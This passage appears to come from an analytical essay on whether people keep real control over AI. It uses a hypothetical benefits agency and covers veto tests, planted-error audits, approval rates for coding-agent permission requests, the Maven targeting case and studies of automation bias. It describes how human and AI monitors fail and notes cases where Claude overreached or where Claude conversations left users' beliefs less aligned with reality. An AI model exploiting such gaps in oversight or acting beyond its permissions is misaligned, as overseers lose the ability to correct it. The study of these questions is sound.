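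This objection is correct and limits what the test can establish. Failing the six conditions is strong evidence that people have lost control of a function, but passing them shows only that people could regain control if they had a reason to try.

Regular practice would help, because it doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious first. The article compares this to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. Each year the agency could have people decide every claim in one district for a month without the AI system. The exercise would keep some staff in practice and show what a return would require. It would also reveal cases in which people and the system disagreed.

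It would reveal less about the rules, because the people in that district would still be applying the system's drafts. To learn more about the rules, the ministry would need to have a few people occasionally write a set from scratch and compare it with the draft on the minister's desk.

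## Testing whether a veto is real

Taking a whole function back is drastic. On most days the minister needs something smaller, the power to refuse one draft and have something acceptable happen instead. The approvers in years 2 and 4 had a similar power over single claims. A real veto is a power to refuse that its holder can use with knowledge, in time, at bearable cost and with effect. An assessor can check for six things:

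- Notice. The holder hears of the decision before it takes effect.
- Time. The holder can examine the decision before the deadline.
- Grounds. The holder has information that could show the decision to be wrong, and some of it comes from outside the system that recommended it. (Whether the holder understands the information needs its own test.)
- A tolerable alternative. Something bearable happens if the holder refuses.
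- Protection. Refusing doesn't cost the holder a job, a promotion or a reputation.
- Effect. The refusal stops the decision, and the same decision doesn't come back the next day in different words.

| | Approvers of claims, year 4 | Minister, year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes, for every claim | Yes for rules and budget, no for claims |
| Time | 40 seconds, enough for easy claims only | Probably enough for rules, less certain for the budget |
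| Grounds | The claimant's file | Doubtful, with one draft and no independent advice |
| Tolerable alternative | Yes, if someone can decide the claim by hand | Yes for rules, since the old ones stay in force; for the budget, only if last year's can continue |
| Protection | Depends on how managers treat slow or mistaken refusals | Depends on Parliament and the press |
| Effect | Yes, if a refusal holds the decision | Partial, since the same system writes the next draft |

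The minister's veto may therefore be real for one document and empty for another, even though the signature is the same.

Protection for people who refuse is easy to overlook, because they can be deterred even when no rule forbids refusal. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a wide gap in rank and experience can stop a junior person from voicing a concern. They apply it to AI agents that are reluctant to challenge a request. Human approvers at the agency could become reluctant too, because an approver who wrongly overrules a system with a better record than any caseworker has made a personal error, while one who accepts a bad recommendation shares the blame with the system and everyone else who accepted it.

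### Acting and watching

The agency's 60 auditors don't have a veto. They review decisions the AI system has already made, so by the time they find that it wrongly turned down a claim, the family has gone without the money.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. They take their definition of control, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", from writing on company boards. Oversight means monitoring what others do. In their scheme, control works before or during an operation and aims to prevent failures, whereas oversight either comes afterwards or sets policy, and mostly detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid the next one. Oversight that is meant to prevent a failure also needs some means of control.

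Whether a person oversees a system or is part of it can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. An inspector at the end of a production line oversees the machines, but is also part of a larger system that controls what leaves the factory. The test of the inspector's veto is whether rejected items stay in the factory.

Having a person in the loop doesn't show that a veto is real. Manheim and Homewood warn that someone whose job is to approve decisions a computer has already reached may add only "a veneer of human oversight" to an automated process. They accept that such arrangements can work if someone designs them to, but they would expect the designer to argue that a particular arrangement does.

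Monitoring still helps a veto indirectly. If the auditors discover that the system mishandles claims from people with two part-time jobs, an approver who hears about it has grounds to stop the next such claim. But by year 6 the ministry had removed the approvers and kept the auditors, whose findings no longer reach anyone who can stop a claim before the system decides it.

### A veto nobody uses

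If the minister has signed every draft for two years, the veto may no longer have any effect, or it may be working perfectly because whoever writes the drafts knows what the minister would refuse and leaves it out.

Barry Weingast and Mark Moran made the second possibility famous among political scientists in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983). Many scholars had inferred from the lack of visible supervision by the U.S. Congress that federal agencies ran themselves. Weingast and Moran replied that supervision would be just as hard to see if Congress dominated the agencies. An agency that expects Congress to punish it for straying, for instance by cutting its budget, doesn't stray, so Congress has little reason to hold hearings or carry out the punishment.

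Weingast and Moran studied the Federal Trade Commission, which pursued businesses aggressively in the 1970s until Congress turned on it at the end of the decade. They argued that the members of Congress who oversaw the commission had wanted it to be aggressive, but many of them left and their successors wanted a less aggressive agency. The usual explanation was that the commission had been out of control and Congress had finally reacted. Weingast and Moran also compared the commission's cases with its overseers' voting records over time, and found that the mix of cases changed with the overseers' politics.

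The argument needs that second step because silence alone is consistent with both explanations. Terry Moe objected in 1987 that they had not shown how the control worked and had neglected other influences on the commission. His objection is fair, since a change in public mood could move an agency and its overseers in the same direction.

At the benefits agency, someone could look for the same pattern when a new minister arrives with known and different views. If the AI system's drafts change before the new minister has refused anything, the unused veto may be influencing them. But the system has less reason than a commissioner to anticipate a refusal, because a commissioner fears for the commission's budget and the system may have nothing to lose. It would anticipate the minister only if its developers had trained it to, or if somebody had told it what the minister wants.

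#### Royal assent

A bill passed by both Houses of the British Parliament becomes law only when the monarch assents. The last refusal was in 1708, when Queen Anne withheld assent from a bill to arm a militia in Scotland. A French fleet was on its way there, and her ministers feared that the militia would be disloyal. She acted on their advice, so even that refusal didn't oppose the government. William III had refused bills on his own judgement in the 1690s.

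British monarchs could still block a law after 1708, the last time one refused assent to a bill. In 1801 William Pitt, the prime minister, wanted to let Catholics sit in Parliament. George III considered this a breach of his coronation oath and made his opposition known. Pitt resigned, and no bill reached the king for him to refuse. A count of refused bills would therefore miss one of the most consequential uses of royal opposition that century.

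Bagehot saw that the royal veto had lapsed in practice by Queen Victoria's time. Because it went unused, each generation of politicians relied a little more on automatic assent, until a monarch who refused a bill against ministers' advice would have risked the monarchy itself. The monarch still has the right to refuse, notice of each bill and time to consider it, but has no tolerable alternative to assent and no protection from the consequences of refusing.

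The minister's veto could also become hard to use. After ten years of signatures, the agency's payment schedule, the supplier's contract and the Treasury's forecasts might all depend on the next signature, and a refusal that was routine in year 6 would be a national scandal by year 16. An assessor should therefore ask what would happen the day after a refusal.

### What a clean record is worth

Approvers who handle thousands of claims leave a longer record than a minister does, and we can calculate how much it proves. Suppose staff approve 1,000 recommendations and refuse none. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. If reviewers never refuse a correct recommendation and errors are independent, the chance of no refusals in *n* recommendations (here, 1,000) is (1 − *pc*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

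| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Chance of no refusals if reviewers catch 80% of errors | Chance of no refusals if reviewers catch 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 92% | 99% |

If 1 per cent are wrong, the clean record is strong evidence against the reviewers, because poor reviewers would produce it over a thousand times more often than good ones. If only 0.01 per cent are wrong, both kinds would almost always produce it, so it is nearly useless as evidence.

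The record can be used to estimate only the product of *p* and *c*. After 1,000 approvals without a refusal, one can be about 95 per cent confident that this product is below 0.3 per cent. That is equally consistent with a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time and reviewers who catch less than a third of its errors, and with a system that is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time and reviewers who catch every error.

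A longer record helps, and the agency has one. In year 4 its approvers reviewed 54,000 recommendations an hour. If 0.01 per cent were wrong, reviewers who caught 80 per cent of the errors would have gone a full hour without a refusal only about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for reviewers who caught 10 per cent. But this calculation requires knowing how often the system is wrong, and the approvers' reviews were supposed to be one of the ways to find that out.

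The formula is also too lenient on reviewers because it ignores the fact that careful people sometimes refuse correct recommendations. If attentive reviewers wrongly refused one sound recommendation in 200, they would have less than a 1 per cent chance of approving 1,000 in a row, even if the system never erred. A record with no refusals is therefore more suspicious than one with a few mistaken refusals.

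### Planting errors

The remedy is to measure *p* by deliberately putting wrong recommendations into the queue and counting how many the reviewers refuse. Airports do something similar when they add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

The agency doesn't need to plant many wrong recommendations. Suppose it plants 50. If approvers refuse 40 of them, their true catch rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent. If they refuse 5, it is probably between 4 and 21 per cent. These ranges don't overlap, whereas the clean record of 1,000 might have come from either group. The catch rate also helps estimate how many real errors were missed. If approvers catch 80 per cent of errors and rightly refuse eight real recommendations in 1,000, they have probably let about two other wrong ones through.

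Seeding has limits, though. Somebody has to know that the planted recommendation is wrong, which is easy for a claim that breaks a clear rule and much harder for a draft budget. Planted errors can also be unlike real ones. If the ministry plants claims from applicants aged 140, it won't learn whether its approvers would catch less obvious errors.

Reviewers who know that errors are being planted will probably look harder. That is welcome if the planting is permanent, but a one-week test would measure unusually careful review. Testers also need a reliable way to stop any planted error that a reviewer approves. An agency can hold back a wrongly approved payment, but people could die if the safeguard failed to stop an air strike on a planted target, so an army would have to run the test during exercises.

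Planting errors tests only whether reviewers notice them. Refusing a planted claim doesn't delay a real payment or embarrass a manager, so a reviewer might pass every test and still be afraid to refuse a real recommendation. To check whether reviewers are protected when they refuse, an assessor would have to find people who had refused real recommendations and see what happened to them.

### Approving what a coding agent does

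The best recent figures on how often people approve requests come from software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes programs and runs commands on its user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before doing anything that could cause damage. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent.

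Anthropic takes the 97 per cent as a sign that many users click through by reflex. By itself it shows little, for the reason just given. Most requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic also says, and a careful user would approve those. The same company's users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are not generally unwilling to say no. A plan comes up less often than a command, and a user who dislikes it can simply ask for another. (Plans are also partly a matter of taste, which would raise the rejection rate however carefully people read them.)

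The stronger evidence is an experiment with a planted error. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more earlier requests.

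At 40 seconds a case, the agency's approvers reached their fiftieth case after 33 minutes.

The reviewers might have done better than the testers, because reviewing was their whole job, whereas it interrupted the testers' work. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, since they worked in an environment set up for the study. And Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome the result, which supported its decision to make the mode with fewer interruptions the default. Even so, these caveats are unlikely to account for the testers missing six in seven blatantly dangerous commands, and the drop over a session is what one would expect if approval becomes a habit.

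In auto mode, a second AI model checks each risky action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89 per cent of the commands that the testers saw. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. An earlier version did less well on real cases in which Claude had overreached, missing 17 per cent of 52. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

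Auto mode is clearly better at avoiding damage than an average person approving each action, but it also hands the veto to the checker. People can still write rules about what the checker must block, and Claude Code goes back to asking them after the checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, but they no longer judge each action themselves. Many had already given that up. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

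*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 interviews with security and AI specialists and describes the same drift in institutions. As agents prove useful, operators review their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand them authority they never meant to give. Interviews can't establish how common this drift is, but the testers' results make the account easy to believe.

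### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

Maven, a Palantir platform, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is about one target every 86 seconds on average. The think tank CSIS says in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that this is ten times what was possible before the system existed.

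Officers worked in parallel, so the 86 seconds don't measure how long each target was reviewed. At that pace, 20 teams working round the clock would have had 29 minutes for each target. Much of the work also comes before a war starts. Defense One (2026) describes a sequence in which intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, such as schools. Others match targets to weapons, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders. Several people in that chain could object. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, or one every three to five minutes, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

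There are still reasons to doubt that everyone in the chain had time to object. With Maven, a user can pick a target that the AI has detected, compare the available weapons and order the strike, all on one screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told Newsweek that officers' time to review targets is "exceedingly small" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). His opinion is informed, but he gave no measurement.

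In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that reviewers in the Gaza war had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mostly checking that the person was a man. The officers said they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Reviewers who caught only a tenth of those errors would still reject about ten of every 1,000 people marked. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

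#### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though some earlier reports gave higher totals. Press reports citing US officials have confirmed American involvement and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* dispute the last of these. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the site, but reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt that it was military. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes there years earlier. It says investigators found that the analyst's note had been missed and that the military's systems did not share information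 with each other.

In either version, the people who could have refused this target had no grounds to do so. Giving them an hour instead of a minute would have helped only if they had used it to look for newer images. The strike shows that a genuine human decision at the end of the chain can fail to protect anyone, but one case doesn't show that vetoes failed across the other thousand targets.

Those responsible have given partial answers. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days (DefenseScoop). Asked about the school, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the military was still investigating and that "we never target civilians". Central Command cited the investigation in declining to comment on whether AI had a role (The Philadelphia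 Inquirer, 2026). The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab.

Cooper's statement about who has the last word could be true even if officers approve everything put in front of them. To show that their veto is real, Central Command could publish how many AI-suggested targets officers have refused and how many planted errors they caught in exercises. The error rate of the system's target suggestions would also help. Tech Brew reported that in US military tests in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures can't be used as that error rate, because CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since then, and because mislabelling a truck is not the same as choosing a wrong target.

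### When to trust and when to check

A person who rarely checks decisions may be behaving sensibly. Suppose it costs an agency £3 to check a claim, a wrong decision does £500 of harm, and checkers catch 80 per cent of errors. Checking is worth the cost if more than 0.75 per cent of decisions are wrong. If the error rate is 1 per cent, the agency should check every claim. If it is 0.01 per cent, the agency should check only a small random sample, which it still needs in order to know the error rate.

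*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a version of this choice in which the AI system also makes a decision. At each step, the system has a planned action and can either go ahead with it ("play") or "ask". At the same moment, the human chooses whether to trust the system or oversee it.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The AI's action goes ahead | The AI's action goes ahead |
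| AI asks | The AI's action goes ahead | The human may keep the action, replace it or shut the system down |

Both players learn from experience where checking is worthwhile. Overman and Bayati prove two results. The first assumes that when either player gains by changing its own behaviour, a single shared score rises by the same amount, and that asking carries a penalty. Under these conditions, if the AI benefits from moving towards acting alone, the human is no worse off. The second assumes that both players receive the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions and for each interaction. The pair then has a safe way to behave that uses as little oversight as possible, and neither player gains by switching alone to a different safe policy.

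The first test used a simple grid world, where the AI's usual route ran through lava added after its training. The simulated human didn't know the goal and could only pick a random move that avoided immediate danger. The AI still learned to ask near the lava, the human learned to oversee there, and the AI reached its goal without touching any lava. In a more realistic test, with tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, language models played both parts and committed fewer safety violations after training.

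The model supports the idea that rare intervention can be compatible with good control, if the interventions come where the danger is. But both results depend on rewards that a designer has to build in, and the players learned because each unsafe action brought a penalty. A ministry whose rules have become harsh may receive no such penalty.

The more serious difficulty is in the top right cell of the table, where the AI plays and the human oversees but can only watch. Overman and Bayati deliberately exclude overrides there to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible, so the human has a veto only when the AI chooses to offer one. If the agency adopted such a scheme for claims, the 60 auditors could concentrate on the cases the system referred to them, but they would depend on the system for notice, which is the first thing a veto needs. The ministry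 could test this too, by planting claims that the system ought to refer and counting how many it decides alone.

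## Testing whether people understand what they decide

The minister could receive a 300-page analysis of every draft, with a month to read it, and still not know which households would lose money. Information gives someone grounds to refuse only if they understand it. But nobody understands everything about their decisions, so an assessor first has to determine what a person needs to understand.

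### Four things to understand

A person may understand a decision's effects (what will happen to whom), the reasons for it (the facts and arguments that led to it), or what the other options were. They may also understand the arrangement as a whole, including who or what does each job and what would happen if part of it stopped.

| | Approver of one claim, year 4 | Minister signing the rules, year 8 |
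|---|---|---|
| Effects | Needed: what this household will get | Needed: which kinds of household gain or lose |
| Reasons | Needed: which facts and which rule produced the result | Needed only where nobody can check the effects directly |
| Options left out | Hardly needed, since the rules allow few results | Needed, because the minister sees only one draft |
| The whole arrangement | Only what happens to a claim after a refusal | Needed: who checks the draft, and who could write another |

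The approver needs the reasons because a payment is correct only if it follows from the facts and the rules. Knowing that a family will get £90 a week doesn't show whether the family is entitled to it. The minister can judge a rule more by its effects, much as the owner of a thermostat needs to know what turning the dial does but not how the device works. But if the effects take years to appear, as with a rule that might discourage people from saving for old age, the minister has to rely mostly on the reasons.

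The minister doesn't have to understand all this personally. Advisers' understanding counts if they answer to the minister and can explain a draft before the deadline.

To test the minister's office directly, an assessor could have auditors work out by hand how a new draft would treat 20 varied households. Without seeing the results, the office would predict whether each household would gain, lose or stay the same. Someone guessing at random would get about seven right on average, and the chance of getting at least 14 right would be less than one in a thousand. The assessor would then ask the office to describe a different rule, predict how it would treat the same households, and name the people who could write that rule if the AI system were switched off.

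### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account of this problem comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from a theory of when people are morally responsible for their actions.

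Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so its behaviour would change to match if those reasons, or the facts they depend on, changed. Good results alone don't establish this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The agency's system could similarly please one minister after another by imitating drafts that earlier ministers had signed, and nobody would find out until a minister wanted something new.

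Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may fairly hold them responsible for the system.

A system can satisfy tracking but fail tracing. Suppose trials show that the agency's drafts respond well to what the ministry cares about, with a few known exceptions. The supplier's engineers know the exceptions but consider the rules the minister's responsibility. The minister accepts responsibility for the rules but believes there are no exceptions, so nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control even if nobody intends to misuse it.

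Tracing is a poor test of whether the minister has control, though, because it requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain. If a single engineer at the supplier understood the system and accepted responsibility, the agency could pass while the minister understood nothing. The condition is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, not that a particular person can get the rules they want.

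The account also leaves open how much the person must understand. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether it is enough to know how a system typically behaves, or whether someone needs expert knowledge of its inner logic. He notes that the framework is deliberately vague so that it can fit different settings. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts the conditions to research and argues that tracing fails if people can't understand, by the standards of their discipline, how the behaviour unfolds. That may suit scientists, whose job is to explain things, but it would be too strict for a minister, who can direct a department without being able to do its work.

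Kozlovski's main point is that reasons don't always favour one option. Suppose the budget can help either carers or young families, and the case for each is equally good. A draft that helps either group tracks the ministry's reasons. If the AI system picks one draft and shows the minister only that, it has satisfied tracking, but no person has made the choice. So the minister needs to know about the options it left out, even if the system is perfectly faithful.

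### Agents that act all day

AI agents make both conditions harder to meet because they take many small actions without stopping for approval. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence. The agent has a decent reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary. But after a week, most of the people it has turned away are students asking for supervision, which the group leader would never have wanted. Someone who understood each refusal could still have missed the pattern.

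Baum and colleagues therefore apply tracking to distal reasons, their term for the plans, values and duties behind many separate actions. The person in charge writes these down in a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda covers the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back. The person later inspects what the agent did, looks for patterns and revises the agenda. The records have to be readable, which rules out a million justifications that no human could get through.

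On this account, responsibility means answerability. The person in charge must be able to explain and justify the agenda. They owe that explanation when something goes wrong, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions.

For the agency, this would mean that the minister states what the rules are for and reviews how a year's decisions affected different groups. This is more realistic than asking anyone to follow every claim, but it depends on the minister having views that didn't come from the system, which is doubtful by year 8. Baum and colleagues say that oversight that is only a formality doesn't count, and that people should put off deploying an agent they can't properly oversee. But a minister whose oversight was only a formality would still be answerable for the results, even without any control over them.

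### Rulers and their experts

This may seem to ask too much. If depending on experts meant losing control, no government would have controlled anything complicated. Health ministers approve vaccines without being able to check the statistics, and kings approved fortifications they could not have designed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves accept that a pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics.

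The objection is right that rulers have seldom been able to follow their experts' reasoning, and that it would be odd to say they had therefore lost control. But they could try to find out what the advice would do by comparing rival experts, checking results, and asking outsiders with nothing to gain. Even with human experts, these checks can fail, because rivals may have learned the same mistakes from the same teachers, results can arrive too late, and a ruler who knows nothing about a subject may choose the wrong outsider. Still, a ruler who uses all three can often catch bad advice without understanding why it is bad.

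If the rivals and outsiders are also AI systems, the value of their checks depends heavily on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that one draft in ten has a serious flaw, and that each AI checker misses a fifth of the flaws but never rejects a sound draft. After one checker approves a draft, the chance that it is flawed falls from 10 per cent to 2.2 per cent. If three checkers approve it and their mistakes are independent, the chance is about 0.09 per cent. But if all three miss the same flaws, the chance is still 2.2 per cent, because the second and third approvals add no information.

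People may not allow for this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed a software developer who gives two agents the same prompt and trusts the answer more if they agree. That is sensible if the agents tend to fail in different ways, but their agreement doesn't show that they do.

The ministry could test whether two checkers make independent mistakes by giving both the same 100 drafts, each with a flaw that people have planted. If each checker misses 20 flaws and their mistakes are independent, both should miss about four of the same ones. If both miss nearly the same 20, the second checker catches almost nothing that the first one misses.

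Questioning the expert also works less well when the expert is an AI agent. Baum and colleagues point out that a manager can ask a human subordinate whether they see why something matters and correct a misunderstanding in conversation. An AI agent's good answer may not reflect how it will behave, and the conversation may not change its behaviour.

AI checkers can still be useful. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the AI checker caught far more of the dangerous ones than people did. An AI checker from a rival company may well serve the minister better than a professor who hasn't read the rules since year 4.

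What remains of the usual reply is strongest where people can see results for themselves. Claimants know whether they can pay the rent, the ministry can send people to ask them, and auditors can check a sample of households by hand. Nobody has to follow the system's reasoning to make these checks, but somebody has to know what the ministry wants for households and recognise when one isn't getting it. If the ministry also relied on AI systems to decide what counted as hardship, measure it and report whether it had fallen, comparing more systems would do little to restore the minister's control.

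### What people do when they could check

People who have the means to check may still not do so. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. It draws on several studies of people who relied too much on AI or took shortcuts when checking it.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people attempted puzzles adapted from a test where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which was sometimes faulty. They accepted its answer 93 per cent of the time when it was right and 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. If an assistant were wrong one time in ten and people accepted its answers at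 these rates, 8.7 per cent of the answers they accepted would be wrong, compared with 10 per cent if they accepted everything.

Shaw and Nave report that a faulty assistant made people less accurate regardless of time pressure or incentives, and that people who trusted AI more deferred to it more. So giving the agency's approvers more than 40 seconds might not be enough. But the puzzles in the study are designed to mislead people, who often get them wrong even without an assistant. An experienced caseworker looking at a familiar kind of claim should do better.

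An explanation can also reassure people who don't read it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each answer. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were links taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones.

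Participants checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10 per cent. They had little reason to check, since nothing depended on the answers. Those who checked trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. A well-referenced justification may make a draft easier for the minister to sign without helping the minister understand it any better.

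Professionals take shortcuts too. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They identified four shortcuts in how developers review an agent's finished work:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did;
- taking passed tests as proof that the code is correct;
- skimming the output and summaries for anything odd;
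- trusting the agent when the subject is unfamiliar.

The last is the most worrying for the minister, because it means people check least where they know least. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". But another developer approved every line because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how the code worked. Several were strict with important software and relaxed about prototypes. Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a project on overseeing coding agents, 12 of 21 experienced users feared losing their own understanding of their code.

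Tests can be a good substitute for understanding the reasons. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that people could treat the code as a black box if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure these captured what was wanted. The ministry could do the same by keeping a list of a few hundred households, with the payment people think each should get, and checking every draft against it. Passing would prove very little if the AI system had written the list.

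These studies support Mitchell and colleagues' claim that people often check badly, but not their stronger claim that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. The experiments didn't follow anyone for months, and the interviews didn't measure anyone's ability before and after. Evidence from colonoscopy on whether people lose skill is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that developers could make the problem worse by training systems on users' approvals, since tired reviewers would then reward drafts that are easy to skim. This feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and haven't shown that it happens.

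Some of their remedies would help either way. For example, reviewers could write down their own view before they see the system's recommendation. A minister who had to say in advance what the new rules should do for carers would at least have something to compare the draft with.

### Feeling a loss of control

Surveys can also ask people whether they feel in control, which is easier to measure than whether they are. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK. Each read three short descriptions of government work, one each on tax, welfare and bail. For each topic, participants randomly received either a version in which human officials did the work or one of four in which AI did. All four AI versions mentioned advantages, and three also mentioned a risk. After each description, participants said how far they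 agreed that the country was losing control over important government decisions, and that "anonymous forces" beyond their control made decisions affecting their lives.

| Description | Felt loss of control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI, with benefits only | About 4.5 |
| AI, with the risk that government comes to depend on it | 5.43 |
| AI, with the risk that people can't contest its decisions | 5.36 |
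| AI, with the risk that people can't see how it decides | 5.43 |

People who read only about the benefits trusted the government more than those who read about human officials (3.71 against 3.21 on average), but felt less in control. So people may welcome an arrangement like the agency's while feeling uneasy about it.

The survey shows that people can feel they have lost control when they have not, because reading a description changed nobody's power over the government. The difference of 1.29 points between those who read about human officials and those who read about AI that government depends on was entirely a difference in feeling. It is also unclear how much of that difference was due to AI, because no group read about human officials whose decisions were just as hard to understand or contest. Such a description might have upset people too. The version about not seeing how AI decides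 also raised concerns about data privacy.

People can also feel content when they have little control. *Who's in Charge?*, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found that people gave favourable ratings to conversations with Claude in which their beliefs, values or actions became less well aligned with reality. Claimants who get the right money on time may feel secure under rules that nobody in the ministry understands. An assessor should look more closely when people are uneasy, but should not take either unease or contentment as evidence of whether control has been lost.

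### Whether understanding counts separately

Understanding isn't enough for control. A retired caseworker might know exactly what every rule does and have no power over any of them.

Actual control of a function requires some understanding of the effects of one's choices, as well as power over the function. Someone at a panel of unlabelled switches can change what happens but can't make it go the way they choose. The minister is in much the same position if they can refuse any draft and replace the system but have no idea what a draft would do.

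This doesn't mean an assessor needs a separate criterion for understanding. Understanding matters to control because people need it to use their powers, which include more than vetoes and reversals. A minister who doesn't know what a draft does has no grounds for refusing it. To ask for something better, ministers need to know what else is possible, and to plan a return to human work they need to know how the arrangement fits together. The assessor should record each gap in understanding under the power it weakens, and not count it again as a further loss.

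For moral responsibility, however, tracing makes understanding a requirement in its own right. People may also reasonably want to be governed by someone who understands the rules, even if a less informed minister could get the same results through good advisers. But that is a view about who should have control rather than a test of who has it.

The facts of the case don't settle whether the minister understands the rules in year 8. If the office, with its advisers, can say how most of the 20 households would fare and describe a workable alternative, the minister doesn't need to know how the AI system drafts. If it can't, the minister can still stop a draft, because the old rules would stay in force, but would have no way of knowing when to stop one.

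## Testing whether outcomes still depend on human choices

To tell whether a minister is directing the agency or is just lucky with what the AI system drafts, an assessor has to work out what would have happened if the minister had wanted something else. Good results don't show which is the case.

### Power and luck

The political theorist Brian Barry treated power and luck as different ways of getting what one wants. He defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much that probability rises if you try (quoted in Lukes and Haglund, 2005, *Power and Luck*). The more opposition someone can overcome, the more power they have. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier but not more powerful.

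Suppose that in year 0 the caseworkers would have done what the minister wanted 50 per cent of the time without orders, and 80 per cent with them. By year 8 the AI system's drafts match what the minister wants 98 per cent of the time, and nothing the minister does changes them. The minister's success has risen from 80 to 98 per cent, while decisiveness has fallen from 30 percentage points to zero.

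Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, called it systematic luck when people keep getting what they want because of their position in society. His main example was business owners under capitalism. Governments need a healthy economy to win elections, so they often protect business without being asked. To tell this kind of luck from power, Dowding looked at whether the owners could respond when someone challenged their interests, which they could do only if they had power.

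Lukes and Haglund object that when people consistently get what they want, chance alone can't plausibly explain it. Businesses, for example, constrain politicians just by deciding where to invest, and past political choices gave them that power. Calling that power luck discourages people from asking how it came about.

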